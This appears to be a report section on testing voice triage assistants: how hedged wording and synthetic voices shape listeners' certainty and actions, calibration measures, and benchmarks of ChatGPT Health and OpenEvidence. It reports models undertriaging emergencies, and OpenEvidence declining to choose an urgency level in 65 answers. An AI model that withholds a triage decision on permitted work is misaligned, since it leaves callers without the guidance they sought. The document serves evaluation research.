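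Kirkland and colleagues did not control whether the voice rose or fell at the end of the sentence. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) studied that directly in *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*. They randomly altered the pitch, loudness and timing of invented words, so listeners could judge only by sound. Twenty French speakers each heard 880 pairs and chose which version sounded more certain and, in a session a week apart, which sounded more dishonest. Words with falling pitch sounded more certain and more honest.

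A word's average pitch did not predict listeners' choices well, which seems to contradict the Swedish experiment with synthetic speech. The results may differ because a rise at the end made some of Kirkland and colleagues' recordings high-pitched. If so, a builder should worry less about choosing a deep voice than about whether instructions end on a falling pitch.

Listeners' judgments of certainty and honesty overlap, so conveying doubt through the voice is also risky. A hesitant delivery meant to make the caller careful could make the assistant sound as if it were hiding something.

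Human speakers, too, often sound more certain than they feel. In *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech* (Pon-Barry and Shieber, 2011), 20 people answered questions about public transport and vocabulary aloud, choosing quickly between set answers. The speakers rated how certain they felt on a five-point scale, and five listeners rated how certain the speakers sounded. In 41% of the 600 answers, the speaker sounded more than one point surer than they felt, and in 8% they sounded more than one point less sure. Some speakers sounded like radio broadcasters even when they were unsure.

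A synthetic voice designed for clear, fluent reading is likely to sound confident even when the advice is uncertain, as a broadcaster's can. In an assistant that writes its answer as text and then converts it to speech, the synthesiser receives only the text, so it will read a guess and a well-supported instruction in the same tone unless the builder marks them differently. Some builders add an "um" or "uh" to make the voice seem more human, but these would make an instruction to ring 999 sound doubtful for no reason. Slower speech also makes the voice sound slightly less confident, but it is easier to justify because many callers are frightened, hard of hearing or writing the advice down.

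### Choosing whether to salt a road

These ratings don't measure what listeners do with uncertain information. Stokes and colleagues tested this by asking people to decide whether to salt a road before a cold night. They recruited 275 Americans online and analysed the answers of the 218 who passed the attention checks.

Each participant started with an imaginary $12,000 and made 12 decisions about whether to salt. Salting cost $1,000. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they lost $3,000. Salting was therefore the better choice whenever the chance of freezing was at least 33%. Triage involves the same kind of threshold, but the stakes here were much lower, because a missed freeze was only twice as bad as needless salting. Participants earned five cents for every $1,000 they had left, and never learned whether the temperature had fallen below freezing.

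Each person got the forecast in only one form. Some saw a graph of the possible temperatures. Others saw the same graph without its temperature scale and read a paragraph giving the most likely low, the range with a 50% chance and the full range. A third group saw the graph without its scale and heard the same paragraph in one of six synthetic voices, three male and three female. The voices paused briefly and slowed down on the numbers and on hedges such as "could potentially".

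People who heard the forecast made fewer rational choices than those who read it or saw the full graph. They more often left the road unsalted when freezing was likely, which Stokes and colleagues call a risky choice, but they also more often salted it when freezing was unlikely. The temperature at which people were equally likely to salt or not was about the same for all three formats. Speech therefore seems to have made people less consistent, rather than just more willing to take risks.

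The listeners didn't notice that they were doing worse. On a scale from 50 to 100, their average confidence in their decisions was 85.5, compared with 82.4 for people who had read the same words. They did not trust the forecast significantly more, rating it 6.7 out of 10, compared with 6.3 among people who read the text and 6.1 among those who saw the graph. Which voice they heard made no clear difference to their decisions, although a higher-pitched voice slightly raised their confidence. In an exploratory comparison, Indian and Kenyan accents got lower trust ratings than British and American ones.

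Stokes and colleagues suggest that listeners had trouble remembering the information. The recording lasted about 30 seconds and contained five temperatures. Most people played it only once, and only 12 wrote the numbers down. A caller would usually hear it only once.

Unlike a triage call, the experiment was about the weather, involved imaginary losses, and gave listeners a graphic to look at. The voices were also designed to hesitate, so the results may not apply to ordinary synthetic speech. The statistical test seems to have treated each person's 12 choices as independent, which would make the difference look more certain than it is.

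The lack of extra trust is the result least likely to apply to the phone. An earlier paper, *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024), tested speech, text and graphs separately, so the speech came without a graphic, as it does on a phone call. People trusted speech most, even though it sometimes led to risky decisions.

Neither study tested advice. Participants got a forecast and had to decide what to do, whereas a triage service chooses the disposition and tells the caller. The results support telling callers what to do. An assistant that read out the possible causes with their probabilities and asked the caller to decide would be setting the task that listeners did worst.

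### Hedges on right and wrong answers

People rely less on an AI system when it says it is unsure. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in the system and less likely to accept its answers than confident answers did. This is useful only if people rely less on the system's wrong answers in particular.

Later papers differ on whether this helped. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) say that accuracy did not improve in the experiment. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) cite it as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve accuracy.

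Poelitz and colleagues' experiment separates the effect of hedging from the effect of hedging in the right place. In their puzzle, a person describes a piece in writing and an AI model tries to pick it from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the model chose. The researchers showed recorded exchanges to 210 people and asked whether they would accept each move. About 36% of the moves were right.

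| What participants got | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With only the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding a description of the chosen piece helped a good deal, without making the model sound any less confident. This supports reading a caller's answers back to them. "I heard that he can lift both arms normally" gives the caller something specific to check, unlike "I may have misheard you."

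The researchers then used the correct solutions to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the right moves hardly changed. No real assistant could do this, because it would have to identify which of its answers were wrong.

Hedges helped little when the model's own uncertainty determined where they went. Acceptance of hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The hedges also led people to reject right moves, with acceptance falling from 87% to 49%, although only 13 right moves were hedged.

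The participants were reading about a puzzle with nothing at stake, so the percentages won't apply to sick callers. The underlying problem should still apply, because people can't tell whether hedges mark the claims that are actually uncertain.

Leaving hedges out also affects how much people rely on an answer. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, cite evidence that people rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones. In their own experiment, bilingual speakers were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than in English. People who run a line in several languages therefore can't assume that a translated hedge has the same effect.

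### Why a model's own confidence is a poor guide

A model's average confidence can match its accuracy even when its confidence in each answer is a poor guide to whether that answer is right. In the puzzle, GPT-4.1 was right 53% of the time, but the probabilities it assigned to its moves averaged 97%. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was, its average confidence in its choice fell to 55%, close to its accuracy. But in random pairs of one right and one wrong move, the right move had the higher confidence only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the moves used in the human experiment, the model did no better than guessing.

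The model's uncertainty also did not reflect an important kind of error. It rose appropriately when the person's description was vague, but it barely changed when the researchers added similar-looking pieces, even though the error rate rose from 19% to 50%. The model's first choice changed in fewer than half of cases. When it did, the new choice was usually one of the similar pieces, and the model's confidence was almost as high as before. An assistant choosing between two drugs with similar names could fail in the same way, though nobody has shown this for speech.

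Hedges based on such a weak signal would be even less useful in triage, where most advice is right. In the puzzle, a simple rule for hedging when the model was unsure would have flagged 57% to 68% of wrong moves and 41% to 48% of right ones. Suppose an assistant tells 1,000 callers to stay at home, and 20 of them need urgent care. If it hedged 60% of its wrong advice and 45% of its right advice, it would hedge to 12 of those 20 callers and to 441 of the other 980. About 97% of its hedges would be on good advice, so callers would soon have reason to ignore them.

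Evidence from triage itself is mixed. In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) built written triage conversations from the hospital records of 4,041 emergency department visits. They gave the completed conversations to 11 language models, which assigned each patient one of five urgency levels and gave every level a score. The researchers counted an error as severe if the hospital had assigned one of the two most urgent levels and the model chose one of the two least urgent.

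Most of the models that made enough severe errors to compare were about as confident, or more confident, when they made those errors as when they were right. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made severe errors, so a builder might be able to use their confidence scores as a warning. But a lower average doesn't show how many severe errors a cut-off would catch, or how many correct answers it would flag. The two models also undertriaged 37% and 41% of cases by the hospital's standard. The conversations were written, and one of the researchers works for Ellipsis Health, which makes the voice agent Sage.

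A model's wording can be a worse guide than its scores. Tao and colleagues had people rate thousands of hedging phrases, then checked whether models used more confident wording when their answers to factual questions were right. Most did this poorly. Telling the models to hedge when unsure helped. On one set of questions, this raised the chance that GPT-5-mini worded a right answer more confidently than a wrong one from 57% to 67%. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that people also hedge to be polite and sound certain to persuade, and a model trained on human writing may learn those habits along with the honest ones.

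Hedges are safest when they are based on something the software can check. A fixed rule can detect when a required answer is unknown, two answers conflict or speech recognition has failed twice. Clinicians can also write a standard sentence for each protocol about causes that nobody can tell apart by phone, such as a stomach bug and early appendicitis. A low confidence score from the model can be an extra reason to ask again or hand over the call, but a high score should never cancel a red flag or a missing answer.

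### Whether hedging informs the caller or protects the provider

People who favour spoken hedges argue that callers have a right to know how uncertain the advice is. A father who hears that a fever can change overnight has a reason to check on his daughter, which is why safety-netting advice begins with what is uncertain. Honesty may also protect trust after a mistake. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites an argument that users can trust a system with imperfect knowledge if it is honest about its uncertainty. Stokes and colleagues' earlier paper cites a finding that readers had more trust in descriptions of medical research that included hedges.

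The argument against hedging is that it can weaken the most important advice. The same paper cites research in which arguments without hedges were more persuasive. A person who is reluctant to go to hospital may hear "it might be worth getting that looked at" as permission to wait until Monday. Politeness makes this worse. Andreadis and colleagues cite a study in which politer speakers conveyed lower risks than blunter ones, and designers usually want voice assistants to be polite.

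Critics also suspect that many hedges are there to protect the provider. If an assistant says it "cannot give medical advice" and then gives some, the company can later say that it warned the caller. Every caller hears the same disclaimer, so it can't help them judge whether the advice they received is doubtful. A provider could reply that callers need to know they are talking to a machine. That is a good reason to tell them once at the start, but not to repeat a disclaimer after telling someone to ring an ambulance.

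None of the experiments described here measured whether a hedge made anyone delay seeking urgent care, so the size of that danger is unknown. The two sides disagree less if the hedge concerns only the cause. "I can't tell whether this is a stroke" informs the caller, and an unqualified "ring 999 now" can follow it. The case for hedging the action itself is weak when the disposition is urgent, because the threshold rule already accounts for the doubt.

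Self-care advice needs more caution, because a caller who finds it too convincing may miss the signs that it was wrong. The assistant should still give a clear instruction, such as "keep her at home tonight", but the warning about what could change should be just as easy to hear. If the voice slows down for the instruction and hurries through the warning, the caller will probably remember only that the assistant sounded sure.

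## Testing whether spoken uncertainty is understood

Even after wording the advice carefully, a builder doesn't know how callers will understand it. To find out, a tester has to measure how often the advice is right when the assistant sounds sure and when it sounds unsure, and what people do after hearing it. Researchers have tried most parts of the procedure proposed below, but separately and usually with text on a screen.

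### Step one: how often the advice is right

The tester gives the assistant spoken cases for which clinicians have already agreed on the right action, and saves the audio of its advice. The tester then groups the advice by wording, such as plain, mildly hedged and strongly hedged, and calculates how often the advice in each group was right. Advice counts as right if it recommends the appropriate action given what the caller could report, regardless of the eventual diagnosis.

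Wordings that the assistant rarely uses need extra test cases. If it hedges strongly in only 50 of 1,000 cases and is right in 35 of them, its true accuracy when hedging strongly could be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

### Step two: one hearing over the phone

The tester then finds out what listeners make of the same kinds of advice:

1. Ring participants on their own phones, so that they hear the advice at phone quality, with any hearing aid they normally use.
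2. Describe a situation, such as a father's symptoms, without naming the cause.
3. Play the advice once, with no replay and no transcript. Participants may take notes if they normally would.
4. Ask what they would do now, before any other question. Better still, have them hang up and dial a test number that stands for 999.
5. Ask, "If 100 callers in this situation got this advice, for how many would it be the right thing to do?"
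6. Ring back the next day and ask which warning signs they remember.

The first case should be an emergency with correct advice, so that no earlier case can affect the most important result. Later cases should include some with self-care advice and warning signs to watch for, and some with wrong advice. The tester must correct the wrong advice before the first call ends.

The question in item 5 is about what action to take, because a listener who hears "a 1 in 10 chance of a heart attack" might otherwise answer "10", even though ringing 999 is clearly right.

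Earlier experiments were easier for listeners. Stokes and colleagues let people replay the weather forecasts, and *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) let listeners repeat each answer once they had played it in full. That study gave 94 people pairs of chatbot answers as text or synthetic speech. Listeners and readers preferred the same answer for only 53 of 100 prompts, close to chance. Some of the disagreement was noise, since each group's average ratings were not perfectly stable. But builders who test wording on readers can't assume that listeners will judge it the same way.

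### Four outcomes

| Outcome | Formula |
|---|---|
| Certainty gap | Average perceived certainty − share of advice that is right |
| Selective following | Share who follow right advice − share who follow wrong advice |
| Needed action | People who choose the needed action ÷ people who heard the case |
| Next-day recall | Warning signs recalled ÷ warning signs spoken |

The tester should calculate the certainty gap separately for each wording, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out when results for different wordings are combined. This hypothetical example covers 1,000 pieces of advice.

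| Wording | Pieces of advice | Right | Perceived certainty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 800 | 92% | 97% | +5 points |
| Mild hedge | 150 | 90% | 75% | −15 points |
| Strong hedge | 50 | 70% | 45% | −25 points |

On average, perceived certainty is 91.1% and accuracy is 90.6%, which looks almost perfect. The fix is to ignore the signs and weight each gap by its share of the advice:

Σ (nₘ / N) × |perceived certaintyₘ − accuracyₘ|

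Here nₘ is the number of pieces of advice with wording m, and N is the total. The result is 7.5 points. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used a similar measure, expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence rating instead of wording.

The average also hides disagreement between listeners. If half hear 95% certainty and half hear 55%, the average is 75%, which none of them heard. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore fit a curve to the whole spread of ratings. Their score multiplies how far the truth would shift that curve by how strongly the raters agreed. Wrong answers scored 2.93 when raters agreed that they sounded sure, and 0.49 when they sounded fairly sure but the raters disagreed. The raters were language models, so a tester would need to repeat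 the exercise with people.

Listeners could show a gap of zero at every level and still be unable to tell right advice from wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same point about models' confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues compared random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. For people who read the models' explanations, the figure was only 59% to 60%, not far above chance.

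Selective following applies the same idea to behaviour. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a listener who always follows its advice will also be right 95% of the time without being able to spot its errors, but will score zero for selective following. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore treats appropriate reliance as both accepting helpful advice and rejecting unhelpful advice. In the puzzle experiment described earlier, selective following was 1 point with the model's original messages and 10 points with hedges where the model was unsure.

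The tester should report this outcome separately for urgent and self-care advice, because the harm from errors differs so much between them. The tester should also report it alongside the third outcome, because a listener who ignores everything also scores zero on this one.

Some listeners would have chosen the right action without any advice. To separate this overlap from real reliance, most researchers ask people to decide first and then let them change their minds. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, and 20 used this method. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two formulas for it:

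- Relative AI reliance: of the people who start wrong and get right advice, the share who switch to it.
- Relative self-reliance: of the people who start right and get wrong advice, the share who keep their own answer.

Callers ring because they don't know what to do, and asking test participants to decide before they hear the advice may make them stick to their first answer. Researchers could instead describe the situation to a separate group, without giving advice, to estimate how many people would have rung 999 anyway.

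### Why ratings of trust or clarity are not enough

Trust can fall without people becoming any better at deciding when to rely on a system. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment in which 384 people saw structured messages about the risks of using AI for health information and 116 did not. The messages lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, but people's confidence in deciding when to use such a system did not clearly change. A tester who looked only for lower trust might have called the messages a success.

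Trust can also rise for bad reasons. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no alternative. Ratings of clarity can mislead in a similar way, as they did when 99 of the 100 Norwegian callers said they had understood the nurse.

People who can better judge when to trust an AI don't necessarily make better decisions. When Steyvers and colleagues matched a model's wording to its confidence, people judged more accurately which of its answers were right, but their own answers did not improve. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment with confidence scores in which people followed high-confidence advice more often but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Callers may likewise recognise that advice is doubtful without knowing what to do instead.

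### Separating the words, the voice and the medium

The main experiment has nine groups, one for each combination of three wordings and three ways of receiving them. The wordings below are each 13 words long and differ only in how they describe the cause.

| Wording | Advice about the 71-year-old |
|---|---|
| Plain | "We must treat your father's pain as a heart attack. Ring 999 now." |
| Hedged | "It's possible that your father's pain is a heart attack. Ring 999 now." |
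| Numerical | "There's a 1 in 10 chance of a heart attack. Ring 999 now." |

The tester randomly assigns participants to three groups. One hears each wording in a neutral voice, another hears it in a hesitant voice, and the third reads it once, with the text shown for as long as the recording lasts.

Comparing wordings within the neutral voice shows the effect of the words, comparing the two voices shows the effect of delivery, and comparing the neutral voice with text shows the effect of the medium. The design can also show how these effects combine. For example, a hedge might be harmless in a steady voice but stop people from acting when spoken in a hesitant one.

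Keeping the length constant matters because Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it was right. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned hedged, neutral or confident wording and included checks for this problem.

The hesitant voice can have an "uh" before the instruction, longer pauses and a rising ending. The tester should edit the audio directly to add these, because asking a speech model to sound hesitant may not produce them. *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four speech models, and none could vary its pace within an utterance when told to. People should then rate how certain each recording sounds. About nine raters per recording is a sensible starting number, since Broukhim and colleagues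 needed about that many per answer for a reasonably stable average.

Testers can learn how hedges affect listeners by choosing the wording at random, but a real assistant doesn't hedge at random. Steyvers and colleagues used one set of data to study both the effect of hedges and how well they work when they match the model's confidence. They showed people randomly chosen wordings, then kept only the responses where the wording matched the model's confidence in that answer. A tester could do the same with the confidence levels from step one to estimate how well the assistant's own pattern of hedging would work.

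| Part of the design | Where researchers have tried it | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived certainty against accuracy | Steyvers and colleagues | Participants read the answers |
| Randomly assigned certainty of wording | *Critical or Compliant?* | Written explanations |
| Hesitant synthetic voices | Kirkland and colleagues | Listeners rated confidence but did not act |
| Same words heard or read | Broukhim and colleagues; Stokes and colleagues | Listeners could replay the audio |
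| Following right and wrong advice | Studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis | Mostly two-stage decisions |
| Emergency advice heard once by phone | None of these studies | New |

### How many people to recruit

The most important result is the share of people who choose the needed action in the emergency. Suppose 90% do so after plain wording and the tester wants to detect a fall to 85%. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number in each group is

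n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.85, this is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 people per group, so nine groups need about 6,100 people. The tester could reduce the total to about 2,000 by pooling groups, for example by comparing all hedged advice with all plain advice. But pooling assumes that a hedge has much the same effect in every voice and in text. To detect an interaction between voice and wording as large as the main effect, the study would need about four times as many people.

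The required sample size also depends on how many people follow the advice at baseline. In the Yorkshire data on NHS 111, only about 69% of callers advised to go to an emergency department went. Detecting a fall from 69% to 64% takes about 1,400 people per group. A small pilot can show what baseline is realistic.

Each person should count once in this calculation. If participants hear several emergencies, the tester can't treat their answers as independent.

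Online studies often exclude people who fail attention checks. Broukhim and colleagues excluded 13% of their listeners for this reason, and Stokes and colleagues excluded 21% of participants. The main analysis here should keep such people, because real callers also lose track of what they hear, and a wording that works only for attentive people isn't safe. The tester can check the phone line before assigning anyone to a group, and should then include everyone assigned.

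### Who must take part

The people who find phone advice hardest are mostly missing from existing studies. Steyvers and colleagues recruited native English speakers with a median age of 34. More than half the participants in the road-salting experiment by Stokes and colleagues were under 35, and all had to be fluent in English. The test should include older people, second-language speakers, people with hearing loss and worried callers, recruited through clinics and community groups as well as online panels.

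Second-language speakers may hear every word and still interpret a hedge differently from native speakers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* reports the probabilities that native speakers of seven languages assigned to expressions of certainty. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher probabilities to the least certain expressions than English, French or German speakers did, and Japanese speakers gave lower ones to the most certain expressions. The study had only seven to ten raters per language. Each rater read their own language, so the study can't show how a Hindi speaker interprets an English hedge, but the differences it found are a good reason to test this.

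Test participants with hearing loss need to hear the advice over a real phone line. A tester who plays them clean audio through headphones would probably overestimate how much they understand.

Worry is the hardest condition to reproduce. Frightening participants would be unethical, and people are calmer when they only imagine a sick father than when they are watching him. Researchers could invite real callers to take part soon after their own problem is resolved and record their worry from 1 to 5, as the Copenhagen helpline did. They could also add time pressure and household noise. Neither approach equals a real emergency, so the results will probably be too optimistic.

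### What automated judges can and cannot score

An audio-language model, which takes in sound and answers in text, can rate thousands of recordings cheaply. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) estimate that human rating costs their company, Salesforce, roughly 100 times as much.

These judges do best when they check whether speech matches an instruction about how to speak. Chiang and colleagues asked speech models to speak in particular ways, such as stressing a word or sobbing. Gemini's scores for the resulting speech had a correlation of 0.64 with human raters' scores, while the correlation between human raters was 0.60.

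Sayyad and colleagues compared Gemini with three human raters on 209 customer-service recordings. On five of eight measures, Gemini agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with each other. But the raters barely agreed on those measures, with correlations of at most 0.17, so Gemini's agreement with them means less. Gemini also missed faults that matter on a phone line. When the researchers distorted eight recordings by clipping the loudest parts, the human raters marked down the clarity of all eight, while Gemini marked down none. Gemini also never marked down clarity when the researchers reduced the sampling rate to 8 kHz, a change that people noticed in about 70% of recordings.

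Judges are even weaker at connecting a tone of voice to its meaning. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) kept the words of a conversation fixed, varied the point at which the speaker began to sound frustrated, and asked which of two replies fitted. People were right about 90% of the time, while the 11 models scored between 47% and 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Flash reached 79% when given both versions together, so testers may get better results by having a judge compare recordings side by side. Newer models may also do better.

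*Represented but Ignored* (2026) found that clear information about tone reached the language model in three of four audio models, but the models underused it. *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested automated judges against linguists' ratings of 860 synthetic utterances and found that no type of judge reliably detected the range of errors that people heard.

Irrelevant features can sway a judge too. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) examined judges that relied on shortcuts such as loudness and added silence. In the loudness test, one judge's explanations always used general terms such as "naturalness" and never mentioned volume, so reading them wouldn't have exposed the problem. The tester should match the loudness of all recordings and trim silence at either end, but keep the pauses that make a voice sound hesitant.

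There is also some evidence that judges favour synthetic speech. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) replaced one turn of a harmless conversation with a newly synthesised version of the same words, and the judges' safety scores rose by 0.014 to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original conversations were already synthetic, so this doesn't prove that judges prefer synthetic speech to human speech. But it is a reason to compare only recordings from the same synthesiser, and not to let a judge decide whether an assistant sounds better than a nurse.

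Judging from transcripts would avoid these acoustic problems but lose the speaker's delivery. Speech recognition software usually deletes "um" and "uh". In one dataset described in *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026), only 7% of the transcripts kept any such word. Readers can also misjudge how sure someone sounded. All 28 participants in *Um, er* (2016) rated a recorded interview extract as more certain than a typed one.

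An automated judge is therefore useful for finding recordings that a person should hear, such as an instruction that ends on a rising pitch, but it can't replace listeners in step two. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's ratings of spoken answers differed from people's by an average of 12 points out of 100, a gap that could easily hide a 5-point fall. Each new version of a judge also needs checking. When Sayyad and colleagues switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new judge ranked the recordings about as well as the previous one but scored several measures much lower than people did.

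### The pass rule

Wording that expresses uncertainty should not reduce urgent action in true emergencies. No experiment can prove that the reduction is exactly zero, so the tester has to set the largest acceptable fall, and the results must rule out anything larger. A "not significant" result isn't enough, because almost any wording would produce one in a small study.

A limit of 5 percentage points would be too generous. Among 1,000 callers with emergencies, it could mean 50 more people failing to act. At the earlier ratio of 50 to 1, that equals 2,500 needless referrals. A limit of 2 points is easier to defend, and gives this rule:

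For urgent advice, uncertain wording passes the test only if the 95% confidence interval rules out a drop of 2 percentage points or more in the share of people who take the needed action, compared with plain wording.

The groups of 680 are too small for this. If 90% of people acted after either wording, the interval would extend about 3.2 points on each side of the observed difference. The tester needs about 3,500 people per group for an 80% chance of passing when the wordings work equally well. The tester can therefore use the nine-group experiment to select the most promising wording, then run a second experiment that compares only that wording with plain wording. A builder who can't run the second experiment should use plain wording for urgent advice.

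Self-care advice needs an additional test, because its uncertainty is meant to make people act later if the illness gets worse. After the first questions, the tester could say that the child has become hard to wake and ask what the participant would do. The uncertain wording should lead more participants to say they would ring 999 at that point, or help them remember the advice the next day, without leading many more to say they would go to hospital straight away.

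The overall result could still hide harm to one group. If a quarter of the participants in the second experiment are second-language speakers, the interval for them will extend about 2.8 points on each side, which is too wide for a 2-point limit but narrow enough for a 5-point limit. The tester could apply the 5-point limit to each group. If a wording fails for people with hearing loss, the assistant should use plain wording for everyone, because it can't reliably tell from a call who has trouble hearing.

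## Testing the whole assistant before launch

An assistant whose wording passes a listening test can still ask the wrong questions, mishear the answers or choose the wrong disposition. A builder can run four kinds of test, starting with the cheapest, to find out whether the parts work together.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Whether the assistant chooses the right disposition when it has the facts | Asking questions, hearing and speaking |
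| Simulated conversations | Whether it asks for the facts | Real people and phone audio |
| Simulated phone calls | Whether the whole system works with a person on the line | Real illness, and problems that nobody thought to script |
| Supervised real calls | Whether it works for the line's own callers | Rare emergencies, unless the test is very large |

An assistant that fails a cheap test isn't ready for an expensive one, but passing is much weaker evidence of readiness, as the best-known written test shows.

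### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that answers typed health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it that month on 60 cases written by clinicians. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. The prompt required the system to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally ask a question first.

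The headline result of a *Nature Medicine* study was that ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies. This figure comes from 64 answers about only two conditions and excludes four classic emergencies that the researchers also tested.

| Emergency | Answers | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 32 | 5 (16%) |
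| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

Combining all three rows gives 17%. Both percentages depend on which conditions the researchers picked, so neither estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. The clearest finding is that ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies but usually told an asthma patient who was getting worse to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its stated reason was often that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In half of these cases, the prompt also included measurements that pointed to failing breathing. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) notes that the system sometimes identified the danger in its explanation but still advised waiting.

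ChatGPT Health also overtriaged 65% of the cases that needed only home care, and 95% when the prompt gave symptoms without test results. Most callers to a phone line have no test results to give. On a triage line, a relative often describes the symptoms. When friends or family played down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 13% of answers to borderline cases, compared with 3% when nobody did. Most of these shifts were towards less urgent care.

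### OpenAI's reply and the argument about format

OpenAI's spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test was misleading because health conversations in ChatGPT don't usually unfold that way. Ramaswamy and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that a system that undertriages emergencies when it has clean clinical information is unlikely to do better with patients' incomplete accounts.

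In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the original cases through six newer models, changing one element of the format at a time. The table shows the results for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged how urgent each free answer was.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Undertriaged |
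|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | One letter | 21% |

The fall from 52% to 17% doesn't show that newer models are safer. The retest used only one of the 16 versions of each case, and ChatGPT Health had undertriaged one of those same four prompts (25%).

The free answers that undertriaged the patient typically advised seeing a doctor that day, and going to the emergency department if, for example, a ketone test was high. The judges scored this advice as care within 24 to 48 hours. None of these answers told the patient to stay at home. In a separate experiment with another asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Three models chose the emergency department in at most 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, but in every run when they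 could answer freely.

The reference answers are also open to dispute. A doctor who audited some of the results did not think the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department.

OpenAI is therefore right that the 52% doesn't measure ordinary use. But the criticism doesn't show that the models are safe, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored. Performance on the asthma case without test results was poor in every format of the retest. A caller who hears "go in if your ketones are high" must own a ketone meter, use it and remember that the advice depends on the reading.

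A voice assistant records a disposition in its software and gives advice in spoken sentences. A tester should score the two separately. If the assistant records "emergency department" but listeners think they can wait until tomorrow, it has failed.

### OpenEvidence and newer models

*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used the same 960 prompts to test OpenEvidence, a service for doctors that looks up medical literature before it answers.

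| | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies undertriaged | 51.6% | 12.5% |
| Home-care cases overtriaged | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| Effect of others playing down symptoms | Clear in borderline cases | None detected |

OpenEvidence undertriaged far fewer emergencies with little more overtriage, so caution alone probably doesn't explain the difference. However, this result comes from the same two emergencies, and all of OpenEvidence's misses came when the prompt gave only symptoms. It undertriaged 25% of those cases, which is the more relevant figure for a phone line. It also declined to choose a level in 65 answers, all for milder cases without test results. A voice assistant that declines to choose must hand the call over, and testers should count it as a failure if it doesn't.

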